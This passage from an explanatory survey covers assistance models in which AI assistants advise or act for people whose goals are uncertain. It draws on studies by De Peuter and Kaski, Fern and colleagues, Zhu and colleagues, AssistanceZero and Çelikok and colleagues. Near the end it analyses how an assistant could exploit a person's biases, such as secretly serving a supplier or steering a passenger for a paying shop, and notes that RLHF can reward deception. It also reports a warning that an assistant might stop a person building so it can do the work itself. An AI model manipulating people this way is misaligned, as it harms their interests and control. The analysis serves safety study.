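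Zhu and colleagues' 2026 paper on proposals gives an upper limit of M√(I/2) for the value of information. Here I is the mutual information between the reply and the unknown parameters, which measures how far the reply can be expected to move the belief. M is the most that the value of later decisions can change per unit of change in the belief. For the museum suggestion, I is 0.33 and M is 1, so the limit is 0.40, just above the 0.381 in the first row. In the last row, the reply is equally informative but its value is zero. An assistant that looked only for informative replies could therefore waste a lot of the person's time.

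To weigh replies properly, a planner can treat the belief as part of the state. With h pieces of advice left to give, the value of advice a′ in state s under belief b is

Q_h(s, b, a′) = Σ_ω,θ b(ω, θ) Σ_s′ 𝒯_ω,θ(s′ | s, a′) [R_ω(s, s′) + γ max_a″ Q_h−1(s′, b′, a″)],

where b′ is the belief after the assistant has seen the person move from s to s′. This is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The equation needs no separate term for the value of information, because a more accurate b′ makes the best next piece of advice better. But the number of possible futures grows very quickly. With 100 possible suggestions and only two replies to each, three rounds of advice can go in 200³ ways, or eight million.

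### Searching a tree of possible replies

De Peuter and Kaski estimate these values by simulation. Their planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that play out many imagined futures and spend most of their effort on the promising ones. For each piece of advice, it works as follows:

1. It draws ω and θ from the current belief, which gives one simulated person with definite tastes and biases.
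2. Starting from the present plan, it picks the advice a′ with the highest value of Q(h, a′) + c√(log N(h) / N(h, a′)). Here h is the imagined history so far, N(h) is how often the search has reached that history, N(h, a′) is how often it has tried a′ there, and Q(h, a′) is the average return that followed.
3. It draws this person's reaction from the person model and moves to the resulting plan.
4. It scores the change with this person's own reward function. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a depth limit or tries a piece of advice for the first time at that point, and adds an estimate of the value beyond there, which is zero for the day trip.
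5. It goes back along the path and updates each average with the return q that followed: Q becomes Q + (q − Q)/N.
6. It draws a new simulated person and starts again. After the last round, it gives the real person the advice with the highest average at the start of the tree.

The formula in step 2 is an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for advice the search has seldom tried. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds the search has tried a museum 950 times with an average return of 0.60, and a garden 50 times with an average of 0.58. With De Peuter and Kaski's setting of c = 0.1, the museum scores 0.609 and the garden 0.617, so the search tries the garden next. The garden's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more, so if its average stays lower, the search goes back to the museum.

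The planner doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree. If 1,000 simulated rounds open with the museum suggestion, half with an art type and half with an outdoor type, about 440 of the art types and 60 of the outdoor types accept. Art types then make up 88 per cent of the simulated people in the branch where the suggestion succeeded, which is what Bayes' rule would give. The averages further down that branch come from this new mixture, so they already reflect what the assistant would have learned.

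De Peuter and Kaski adapted the method from an earlier algorithm by Guez, Silver and Dayan, which handles uncertainty about transitions but uses the same reward function in every round. The adapted version draws a new reward each round, so a garden can score well with simulated garden lovers and badly with others. De Peuter and Kaski rejected a simpler method, Thompson sampling, because its results vary too much between runs. It draws one person from the belief and gives the advice that is best for that person.

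The planner draws its simulated people from the assistant's list of 1,024 weighted candidates, each a complete setting of ω and θ. This particle filter is simpler than the one for the forgetful person because, after a real reply, the assistant changes only the candidates' weights, scaling each one by how likely that candidate was to give that reply.

The list never gains new candidates, which limits what the assistant can learn. A list of 1,024 equally weighted candidates holds 10 bits of uncertainty, while 20 topics that each interest the traveller with probability 0.3 hold 17.6 bits. After enough replies, most of the weight will sit on the few candidates that fit best, even if none of them fits well. De Peuter and Kaski saw signs of this late in their simulated sessions, when the belief had little uncertainty but large errors. A planner that is meant to gather useful information will gather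 little once its belief is concentrated on a few wrong candidates, because it will calculate that more information has little value.

The search also takes a lot of computation. For the day trip, it ran 750,000 rounds per piece of advice and looked two pieces of advice ahead. Each simulated reaction depends on the Q-values as the person sees them, which take a separate 500-step search to compute. The program therefore stored results for reuse, and it planned with a sample of only 100 candidates so that it could reuse them more often. With about 100 possible suggestions, the rounds average 7,500 per opening suggestion but only 75 per pair of suggestions, and the person's different reactions divide them further. The confidence bound helps by concentrating the rounds on good pairs. However, a search of this depth can't account for the value of information that only becomes useful three or four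 suggestions later.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

An assistant needs less of this machinery if people reveal their goals quickly without prompting. Fern and colleagues built their assistant on this idea. They call its task a hidden-goal MDP, which we can think of as a collection of MDPs, one per goal, that share the same states. The assistant starts each task in one of these MDPs without knowing which, and the goal stays fixed until the task ends.

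The proof that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete starts from a logical formula of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃…", followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. The person secretly picks one clause as their goal and sets the "for every" variables by flipping coins. The assistant sets the "there is" variables and earns a reward of 1 if the person's clause is true. It can expect the full reward only if it has a way to make every clause true however the coins land, which is possible exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

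Unlike someone planning a trip, the person in this proof makes moves that reveal nothing about their goal until it is too late to help. Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, where these hardness results first appeared, therefore defines an easier problem called a helper-action MDP. Before each of the person's moves, the assistant offers help with one move, such as opening a door. If that move is good for their goal, the person accepts and gains one point. Otherwise they ignore the offer and lose nothing. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the world involves chance, but a very simple rule performs almost as well as the best policy.

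The rule is myopic, meaning it considers only the next step. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by each goal's starting probability. Its regret is the number of refused offers, because an assistant that knew the goal would never be refused. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the starting distribution over goals, −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g).

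The proof works because every refusal at least halves the total weight of the remaining goals. If the offer suited goals with at least half of the weight, the refusal rules those goals out. If it suited less than half, the move the person made instead suits no more weight than the offer did, and only goals which that move suits can remain. After n refusals, the remaining weight is at most 2⁻ⁿ. It always includes the true goal's weight, p(g), so n can't exceed −log₂ p(g), and the average number of refusals over all goals is at most the entropy. With eight equally common dishes, a cook will refuse at most three offers. If half of all cooks want soup, a quarter want stew, and an eighth each want curry and pie, the average is at most 1.75 refusals.

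No other rule could do much better in general, since in some problems every assistant has an expected regret of at least half of log₂ of the number of goals. An assistant with no information about how common each goal is can treat them all as equally common, and its regret will still never exceed log₂ of their number. The guarantee depends on people never refusing suitable help. If their replies follow a softmax rule, every reply has a nonzero probability under every goal, so the assistant can't rule any goal out and the list of possible goals stops halving.

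For more general problems, Fern and colleagues use a rule that weighs the goals by their current probability:

H(s, a) = Σ_g P(g | observations) Q_g(s, a),

where Q_g is the value of action a if the assistant knew that the goal was g. This averages over complete plans, one for each goal, so unlike the average-reward method it allows for different people reacting differently. But each of those plans assumes a known goal, so the rule acts as if all doubt will disappear after the next step. It will therefore never pay even a small price for information, such as the time it takes to ask a question.

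Twelve graduate students tried the assistant in two games. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. After each move, the assistant could open one door for them. The better of two versions reduced the number of actions by 55 per cent on average, compared with the fewest a person would need alone. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25 per cent, and an assistant given the goal would have reduced it by 78 per cent. In the other game, the students cooked one of eight recipes while the assistant fetched and mixed ingredients. One version reduced the number of actions by 64 per cent, and a more cautious one, which waited until the recipe was fairly certain, reduced it by 54 per cent.

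The team also tested the method on 810 recorded requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant revised its three suggestions after each click by a simulated user. The average was 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an existing tool and about 2.6 for the Windows default.

Deeper search added little. In simulations of the door game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent, but the time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen it made no clear difference. Someone who sets off towards the gold has already revealed a good deal, so the assistant gains little by planning to find out more. The opposite is true of the person who never thinks of the museum, because the assistant would never learn from their ordinary behaviour whether they like art.

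### When checking a proposal takes effort

Refusals are harder to interpret when people also turn down advice because it is too much work to check. In Zhu and colleagues' response model, the person weighs their gain from a proposal, ΔV, against a burden, ρg(d), which grows with the distance d from the current design and varies from person to person. The assistant doesn't know the person's goal or the values of ρ and the response rate β, but every reply gives some evidence about all three.

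A person is more likely to accept than refuse when ΔV is greater than ρg(d). Zhu and colleagues asked which proposals reveal most about ρ, using Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the possible replies depend on a parameter. For a single reply, with p as the probability of acceptance, it is

I = β² g(d)² p(1 − p).

One example in the paper has β = 1, ρ = 0.5, a gain equal to the distance, and a burden equal to the distance squared.

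| Distance | Gain | Weighted burden | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.0006 | 0.3 |

Replies to small or huge changes reveal little about ρ, because anyone can easily check a small change and nearly everyone refuses a huge one. The most informative proposal is in between, at a distance of about 3, where the person will probably refuse.

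Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is always more likely to be refused than accepted, as long as the burden grows without limit and eventually outpaces the gain. At the distance where both replies are equally likely, p(1 − p) is at its maximum, so a slight increase in distance barely changes it. Because g(d)² is still rising there, going slightly further increases the product of the two factors. At a shorter distance where acceptance is more likely, both factors are smaller than at the even point, so the product can't reach its maximum there.

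An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will therefore tend to miss the proposals that reveal most about how much this person can check. But the theorem covers only ρ, and a proposal that reveals a lot about ρ may reveal little about what the person wants. Zhu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why refusals can be useful, but their planner doesn't seek information for its own sake.

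The planner looks two proposals ahead. It keeps an exact belief over a grid of possible goals, burdens and response rates, which comes to 1,152 combinations in the corridor task. For each possible first proposal s̃, it works out the probability of each reply and what the belief would be afterwards, then finds the best second proposal under that new belief:

Q₂(s, b, s̃) = P(accept) max Q₁(s̃, b_accept, ·) + P(refuse) max Q₁(s, b_refuse, ·).

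If the person refuses the advice, their state doesn't change. At the end of the search, the planner scores the final state by its average value under the current belief about the person's reward.

The corridor task has four branches, and the assistant can make five proposals. Each step into a wrong branch worsens the outcome, down to −10.5 at the branch's end. The best of the assistants that planned one proposal ahead kept proposing the far end of a branch, six steps away, and simulated people with ρ = 0.3 accepted only about one in twenty of its first proposals.

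The two-step planner first suggested a point four steps away, halfway along a branch. If the branch is the right one, this offers a gain of 5.5 for a burden of 4.8, and the person accepts with probability 0.67. If it is wrong, they almost never accept. With four equally likely branches, the expected acceptance rate is about 17 per cent, and 17.5 per cent of the simulated people accepted. Acceptance makes it almost certain which branch the person wants, and going the rest of the way then offers a gain of 4 for a burden of only 1.2. An assistant that knew the person's goal, ρ and β reached the goal in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 51.5 per cent for the planner.

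These results don't show that anticipating what the planner will learn from a reply helps. Zhu and colleagues also tested a planner that looks two proposals ahead but assumes while planning that the first reply won't change its belief, although it does update after real replies. It succeeded in 76.5 per cent of the corridor runs, 25 percentage points more than the full planner. They explain that proposals along the branches produce informative replies anyway, so planning for information is partly redundant. That could explain equal success rates, but it hardly explains why the full planner did so much worse. The short horizon may be part of the reason, since a planner that looks two proposals ahead in a task with five can misjudge when to investigate and when to move on. A planner that roughly approximates future learning can therefore do worse than one that ignores it.

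Zhu and colleagues designed a second task to isolate the effect, with two goals and two proposals. The person values their preferred goal at 5 and the other at 4. On the way to each goal is an intermediate stop, worth 1 on the preferred side and −3 on the other. Proposing a goal straight away looks attractive but reveals little, because the person accepts the preferred goal with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.88. A person who accepts the wrong goal is then stuck, because switching would gain them 1 point for a burden of 8. Proposing an intermediate stop offers the person less but reveals more, because they accept the one on their preferred side with probability 0.62 and the other with probability 0.03. If the assistant knew ρ and β, acceptance would raise its estimate of the probability that the person prefers that side from 0.5 to 0.95, and refusal would lower it to 0.28.

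The full planner opened with an intermediate stop every time, and 81.5 per cent of its runs ended at the preferred goal. The planner that ignored future learning never opened with a stop and reached the preferred goal in 55.5 per cent of runs, about the same as a one-step planner. Anticipating the reply therefore improved the success rate, but it raised the average final value only from 4.54 to 4.73, because missing the preferred goal loses just one point. When Zhu and colleagues made the wrong stop less unpleasant, at −1 instead of −3, replies became less informative and the full planner also went straight for a goal. In both tasks, the simulated people followed the planner's response model exactly.

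### Learning the predictions that planning needs

A grid of 1,152 combinations or a list of 1,024 candidates is far too small for many real tasks. *AssistanceZero* works on a building task in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person who can see the design of a house starts to build it, and an assistant that can't see the design builds alongside them. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the design and loses 1 point if it takes it further away. This assistant acts instead of advising, but it also has to plan while the reward is uncertain.

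The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The resulting assistant didn't help at all. Its reward depended partly on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong, so the feedback was very noisy. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing or removing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. After extensive tuning, the best PPO version built 7 per cent of the house, but only when the researchers rewarded the assistant solely for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

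They suspected that PPO was struggling to use this noisy feedback to learn both what the person wants and how to help. AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also estimates the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house and predicts the person's next action.

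For each assistant action it considers, the tree search samples the person's next action from the network's prediction, works out the resulting building, and estimates the reward by averaging over the network's prediction of the house. If a block has a 70 per cent chance of belonging in a location, and the location should otherwise be empty, placing the block there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network's input also includes the session's history, so each simulated action by the person can change the predicted house, much as a reply changes the belief in De Peuter and Kaski's tree.

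Here the belief comes from training examples instead of Bayes' rule. The assistant trains with a simulated person on thousands of episodes. The training program has the true design for each episode, so it can correct the network's predictions directly. This method avoids listing the candidates, but the predictions may be poor for a house or person unlike those in training.

When tested with a simulated person on houses it had never seen, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the network's suggested actions, so the network had apparently gained the benefits of planning during training. In a smaller test, a version without memory of the session gave no help, presumably because it couldn't use the person's earlier actions as evidence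 about the design.

The choice of simulated person made a large difference to how well the assistants worked. The researchers compared eight person models with recordings of five people building houses. Two of the models had learned by reinforcement learning to build the house for maximum reward, one of them with added randomness that approximates the softmax rule. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast. The softmax-like model finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent. Models that copied the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. Assistants trained with models that combined copying with tree search generally worked best across the different simulated people. Those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. The softmax person models in the other planners may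 also differ from real people in this way, and tests with simulated people can't reveal it.

In the final test, 16 people each practised once and then built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built something wrongly and the person removed one or two of the blocks, it often removed the other wrong blocks.

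## Advising compared with acting for the person

When *AssistanceZero* placed blocks correctly, people had less building to do, but when it placed them wrongly, people had to remove them. Any assistant that acts for a person involves this trade-off. Acting can also get around the person's biases. A traveller who won't consider anything more than 500 metres away will refuse every suggestion of a distant garden, but an assistant that can edit the plan can add the garden anyway. The traveller may then love it, or they may have been refusing because of a bad knee, which the assistant mistook for a bias.

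An adviser can take more risks than an assistant that acts for the person, because bad advice does no harm unless the person follows it. Suppose a castle would add 6 points to the day of a traveller who loves castles and take 5 points from one who doesn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that this traveller loves them. An assistant that fills in the plan itself should leave the castle out, because the expected value of including it is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6 points. An adviser should mention the castle, because if the traveller accepts only when they would enjoy the visit, the suggestion is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. De Peuter and Kaski argue more generally that an assistant acting under uncertainty must be more risk-averse than one that advises, since it can't rely on the person to stop it.

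The benefit depends on the person telling the two cases apart. If they accept a castle they would enjoy with probability α_good and one they would regret with probability α_bad, the suggestion is worth

2.4 α_good − 3 α_bad.

For someone who accepts everything, this is −0.6, the same as if the assistant had added the castle itself. The suggestion is worth making only if α_bad is less than 80 per cent of α_good.

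### Learning first or learning while helping

Many assistants that act for the person have to learn the reward before they start. In a 2020 workshop paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that it is better to learn and help at the same time, because the assistant can then focus on learning what its next decisions depend on.

Suppose a traveller will answer two questions and is equally likely to spend the day in the old town or the harbour. There are four possible questions: those about churches and antiques matter only in the old town, and those about boats and seafood matter only in the harbour. Each answer is worth 1 point if it concerns the area the traveller visits and nothing otherwise. An assistant that must ask both questions before planning starts will gain 1 point on average, while one that can wait until the traveller has picked an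 area will gain 2.

An assistant that can mix learning and helping can still choose to ask all its questions first, so if it plans perfectly, it can't do worse than one that must ask them first. Real planners are imperfect, and in Zhu and colleagues' corridor task, the planner that anticipated what it would learn did worse than one that ignored it. The argument therefore applies to the best possible assistant, and experiments are needed to find out whether an actual assistant benefits.

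Mixing the two also lets an assistant use evidence that is too weak to act on alone. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, considers a robot entering a place where a person has been living or working. The person has already arranged things to suit themselves, so the robot can infer what to leave alone, which people often forget to mention. But a robot that only maximised the inferred reward would tend to keep everything as it was. Shah therefore uses the inference as a starting belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person. An assistant could treat a half-finished trip plan the same way.

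### Advice against automation in two simulations

De Peuter and Kaski ran their day-trip experiment 75 times, each time with 100 new sights and a new simulated traveller. About half of the travellers had the 500-metre bias. In each run, the same traveller received every kind of help once. De Peuter and Kaski then compared the value of the plans after up to 30 interactions, counting each change the traveller made and each question they answered as one interaction.

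They tested an assistant that only advised and one that could also change the plan itself, and compared both with four baselines:

- The traveller planned alone.
- In "IRL then automation", the assistant watched the traveller plan alone for a while, inferred their tastes and biases, and then started again from an empty plan and filled it in itself.
- In "preference learning then automation", the assistant asked which of two complete day trips the traveller preferred, choosing the questions that it expected to reveal most, and then made the plan.
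- In "partial automation", the assistant acted by default but could hand over to the traveller for one step when it was unsure, and learnt from what they did.

From 18 interactions onwards, travellers who received only advice had significantly better plans than those with any of the baselines. Advice improved plans slowly at first because the traveller had to add every sight, while an automating assistant could fill in a plan at once. When the adviser could also edit the plan, the results were better than the baselines from 8 interactions onwards.

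De Peuter and Kaski repeated the experiment with 50 travellers who didn't have the distance bias, and with an assistant that knew this. Advice alone was now ahead from 9 interactions onward, and letting the assistant edit the plan as well brought no significant further gain. Direct editing therefore seems to have helped mainly by getting around the bias.

The adviser's estimates of the travellers' rewards were slightly more accurate than the automating assistants', but De Peuter and Kaski think this difference was too small to explain its lead. They attribute more of the lead to the travellers' refusals. A traveller who doesn't want to visit a castle can reject an adviser's suggestion to do so, whereas an automating assistant that makes the same mistake adds the castle to the plan.

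The adviser needed two interactions to identify with 95 per cent accuracy whether a traveller had the distance bias, and travellers accepted far more of its advice over the first five. After ten interactions, acceptance fell sharply, although the adviser's estimate of the reward was no worse. Travellers also became less willing to accept sights picked at random, which suggests that few of the remaining sights would improve the plan. A falling acceptance rate is therefore not a reliable sign that an assistant has misjudged someone's tastes.

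The second experiment simulated a shop with three products, over 20 runs of 50 steps each. At each step, the owner chose how much of each product to make, up to 12 units in total, before seeing the demand. Sales earned a profit, unsold goods cost money to store, and unmet demand carried a penalty for lost future business. The assistant didn't know how large these profits and costs were. The simulated owners planned for a single guess at demand, equal to the mean plus θ times the standard deviation, so an owner with a positive θ was too optimistic. The experiment had no preference-learning baseline, because the shop couldn't wait while the owner answered questions.

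| Kind of help | Average reward over 50 steps | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Automation with the true reward | 187.6 | 7.6 |
| Advice | 185.5 | 8.5 |
| Advice with automation | 175.0 | 8.3 |
| IRL then automation | 165.6 | 9.0 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 | 8.7 |
| None | 123.7 | 11.7 |

Advice closed about 97 per cent of the gap between an owner working alone and an assistant that knew the true reward. But the owner had to make all 50 decisions, while the best version of IRL followed by automation took over after ten. The 40 extra decisions earned about 20 points, or half a point each, which a busy owner might not find worthwhile.

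The ranking changes if the owner wants to make fewer decisions. With very few interactions, the best method was to automate from the starting belief without watching the owner. Advice with automation was best from 19 interactions until advice alone overtook it at 50.

Advice with automation earned less than advice alone over the whole run, which is odd because that assistant could have given the same advice without acting on the shop itself. A perfect planner with a correct belief would lose nothing from the extra options. The assistant probably acted on some wrong beliefs that the owner would have corrected, though the extra options may also have made planning harder.

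Inferring the owner's bias had a smaller effect. The adviser earned 179.9 when it assumed that every owner was optimistic, 175.5 when it assumed that none was biased, and 173.3 when it assumed that all were pessimistic. The adviser that assumed no bias still earned about 10 points more than IRL followed by automation, which was half the full version's lead.

These experiments can't show that advice is safer with real people, because the simulated people decided as the assistant's model assumed. The travellers were good at refusing bad advice because the simulation set their β₂, the rate at which they compared advice with their own ideas, high. The assistant did wrongly assume the same β₁ for everyone, but this didn't affect the quality of its help. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test larger errors in the person model.

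The number of interactions is also only a rough measure of effort. Comparing two complete day trips counted as one interaction, the same as adding one museum, so the count probably understates the effort preference learning required. It also understates the effort advice required, because it left out reading a suggestion and thinking it over.

### Acting unless the person objects

An assistant can also act by default while leaving the person free to overrule it. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) study this arrangement in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, where a "centaur" is a decision-maker that is part human and part AI. At each step the assistant announces an action, and the person either lets it happen or does something else and incurs a penalty c, which represents the effort of stepping in. The assistant has to infer both c and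 the person's biases. In Dimitrakakis and colleagues' earlier model of overriding, the assistant already knew both.

The simulated people are optimistic about the assistant. They expect it to do what they want from the next step on, so they have to judge only the current action. They override it when

V(s) − Q(s, a) > c,

where V(s) is the value of doing what they think best and Q(s, a) is the value of the assistant's action, both by their own reckoning.

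In the main example, someone wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. They set out sure that they can resist, but give in when they get close and later regret it. Çelikok and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. Suppose k is 7.5, as in their simulations. Suppose also that a doughnut is worth 4 and the vegan meal, three steps further on, is worth 10. From nine steps away, the doughnut is worth 4/68.5 = 0.06 to the person and the meal 10/91 = 0.11, so they intend to have the meal. From one step away, the doughnut is worth 0.47 and the meal 0.32. With ordinary discounting by a factor of 0.95 per step, the meal would be the better choice from any distance.

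The person has asked a self-driving car to take them to the vegan restaurant. What the car can do for them depends on the cost of overriding it:

- With a cost of 0.2 or less, they take over whenever they disagree, and end up at the doughnut shop.
- With a cost of 0.4 or more, the car can drive straight past the doughnuts.
- In between, they would stop the car at the doughnut shop, but they will put up with a detour that avoids it and adds two steps.

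In the middle case, the car first tried the shortest route. After the person overrode it, the car updated its belief and took the detour on later trips. The person then did much better than they would have alone. Calling that an improvement assumes that the doughnut is a mistake. Çelikok and colleagues build in this assumption by scoring every route without discounting, but the car couldn't have learnt it from watching someone eat doughnuts.

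The same reluctance to step in can also harm the person. They will tolerate any action that they estimate loses them up to c, and at every step they expect the assistant to do better afterwards. If it doesn't, the losses add up. With no discounting and c = 0.3, an assistant could lose them up to 3.6 points over twelve steps without ever giving them enough reason to step in.

In a second simulation, the person had to collect food and keep a shelter standing. They overestimated the risk of moving and thought diagonal moves always failed, when these failed one time in ten. The assistant worked out the person's mistaken beliefs within about ten steps and did better than the person alone, because in some situations it could get them to allow a diagonal move. Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the two sets of beliefs, so that the assistant was the one mistaken. It learnt from being overruled,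 so overrides can correct an assistant's beliefs about the world as well as its beliefs about the person. The assistant soon did about as well as the person, while a version that ignored the person performed very badly.

The assistant and the person may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In another example, a rover collects rocks and can measure their quality from a distance. The assistant knows that the sensor is good, but the person thinks it is nearly useless. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant knows readings are right 95 per cent of the time and the person thinks 55 per cent. If both start at even odds, one favourable reading makes the assistant 95 per cent sure that a rock is good, while the person would need about 15 in a row to be as sure. The person will therefore stop the rover from picking up the rock, and convincing them may take longer than driving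 to every rock for a close look. They would refuse an adviser's recommendation for the same reason.

### Letting people choose from a shortlist

Many comparisons of these arrangements use simulated people. The wildfire study by Straitouri and colleagues is a large exception, with 1,600 participants who each played ten rounds. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, while fire could spread at random from the other burning tiles to healthy neighbours. An untreated burning tile burnt out after three steps. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

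An AI agent that had learnt the game rated every burning tile, and the system rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1. The player could choose only tiles rated within ε of the best one, apart from a small random element. With ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, for example, ε = 0.1 leaves two tiles to choose from. At ε = 0 the AI agent makes nearly every decision, and at ε = 1 the player has a free choice.

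At the best setting, around 0.1, players with the shortlist earned 29.65 per cent more reward than players with a free choice, and 2.31 per cent more than the AI agent playing alone. The second difference was small but statistically significant. The reward was negative and counted the tiles that caught fire, so if a free player lost 100 tiles over several games, the AI agent would lose about 72 and a player with the shortlist about 70. The AI agent alone would therefore have achieved about 94 per cent of the improvement, with no effort from the player.

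The study is good evidence that people can add something to a stronger AI agent without judging when to trust it. But the AI agent had trained on the same score that the players were trying to maximise. An assistant that drew up a shortlist of sights for a traveller would have to guess the traveller's tastes, and might drop the castles by mistake.

Straitouri and colleagues found the right amount of freedom with a search that tries the middle of each range of ε, drops the ranges that do clearly worse, and halves the rest. Since the full range includes both the AI agent alone and the person alone, the best setting can't be worse on average than either. The run they illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, so it yields a setting for a population of players. The best setting might be quite different for one person, or for different moments in a game, which the system doesn't distinguish. They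 caution that they tested only one toy game.

### Refusing good advice and accepting bad advice

People do refuse good advice. Çelikok and colleagues cite an experiment on bail decisions in which the machine's advice was more accurate than the decisions people made after seeing it. They also cite a study in which people sometimes did better with slightly worse advice, because the best advice was too hard to follow. In a third study, people who could adjust an assistant's freedom to act misjudged how well it was doing, because they didn't account for how much depended on chance. Such a person might take control away from a good assistant after a run of bad luck.

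People are also wary of letting an AI system act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisers answered each one, and the researchers used a questionnaire about each participant's values to vary the answers. One adviser recommended the option those values favoured but gave other reasons, another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option, and the third matched the participant on both. Asked which adviser they would rather consult, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but not their decision, in 40 per cent of cases.

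Participants then considered new tasks. They turned down all three advisers in 12 per cent of cases when asked to consult one, and in 38 per cent when asked to let one act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the difference supports the view that people want to make the final decision themselves. It also suggests that people care about the reasons for a recommendation as well as the recommendation. The person model in the day-trip experiment leaves this out, since its travellers respond only to the value of the suggested sight.

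Park and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it is correct, and that people may examine the system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

To see how much this might matter, we can add a persuasion bonus to the two-step person model, so that people overvalue the advice by 0.6 when they compare it with their own idea. With β₂ = 10, someone offered a sight worth 0.5 less than their own idea would normally accept with a probability of 0.7 per cent. The bonus raises this to 73 per cent. Acceptance of a sight worth 0.5 more than their own idea hardly changes, because it was already above 99 per cent. In this example, persuasion removes most of the person's protection against bad advice.

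De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could lead people to follow bad advice. They also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of the person could use it to "weaken the agent's control, for example by exploiting its biases", where "agent" means the person.

The shop example shows how this could happen. Suppose average demand for a product is 2 units with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the owner's θ is 2. The owner then expects to sell 3.5 units. An assistant that secretly served the owner's supplier could recommend making 4, and the owner would see nothing wrong. Similarly, the self-driving car can predict how close its passenger can get to a doughnut shop before giving in. It could use this to avoid the shop or, if the shop paid for customers, to drive close to it.

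An assistant that works as intended has no reason to do this, because it succeeds only if the person's own reward is high. *AssistanceZero* contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to produce answers that people rate highly and can therefore reward it for deceiving or manipulating them. But this protection holds only if the designer has set the assistant to maximise the person's reward and the assistant infers that reward correctly. An assistant with the right θ and the wrong ω could do harm while trying to help. If it wrongly believed that a traveller loved castles, it would look for the suggestion that their biases made hardest to refuse, and so would get fewer of the refusals that could correct its mistake.

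De Peuter and Kaski suggest that the person model include the biases that make people follow bad advice, so that the assistant can allow for them. This would help a well-meaning assistant that understands the person's tastes, but it would also show a manipulative one more of the person's weaknesses. They also expect advice to keep assistants understandable, because an adviser has to convince people. The findings on explanations make this less reassuring, since an explanation can convince someone without helping them judge the advice.

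Çelikok and colleagues set a firmer limit by requiring that the assistant never rule out an option for the person. In their model, the person can ignore the assistant and override all its actions. This freedom is useful only if overriding is easy, but the car could keep its passenger away from the doughnuts only because overriding took some effort. Making it easier to override the assistant will protect people better from its mistakes but less well from their own. The assistant could regularly show the person the current plan next to the one they would probably have made alone, to catch losses too small to object to one at a time.

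A designer could also let the assistant use θ to interpret what people do but not to choose its advice. The assistant would still understand that a traveller who refuses a distant garden may like gardens, but it would suggest whatever would be best for someone without biases. This would rule out targeting a weakness, but also harmless adjustments, such as suggesting a nearby garden to someone who won't consider a distant one.

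An assistant could test whether refusals protect a particular person. De Peuter and Kaski measured how often their simulated travellers accepted random suggestions, and a real assistant could occasionally include a harmless random suggestion, with the person's agreement. If the person accepts these about as often as the suggestions the assistant chose for them, their acceptance is weak evidence that the advice is good, and the assistant should be as cautious as if it were making the changes itself.

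## When the person acts in order to be understood

The models so far assume that the person's behaviour follows a fixed rule, in which tastes, biases and advice determine how likely each action is. But people who know that an assistant is learning from them may act partly to influence what it learns. For example, a traveller who likes museums and gardens equally, and already has three museums in their plan, might add a garden next so that the assistant doesn't conclude that they only like museums.

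### The assistance game

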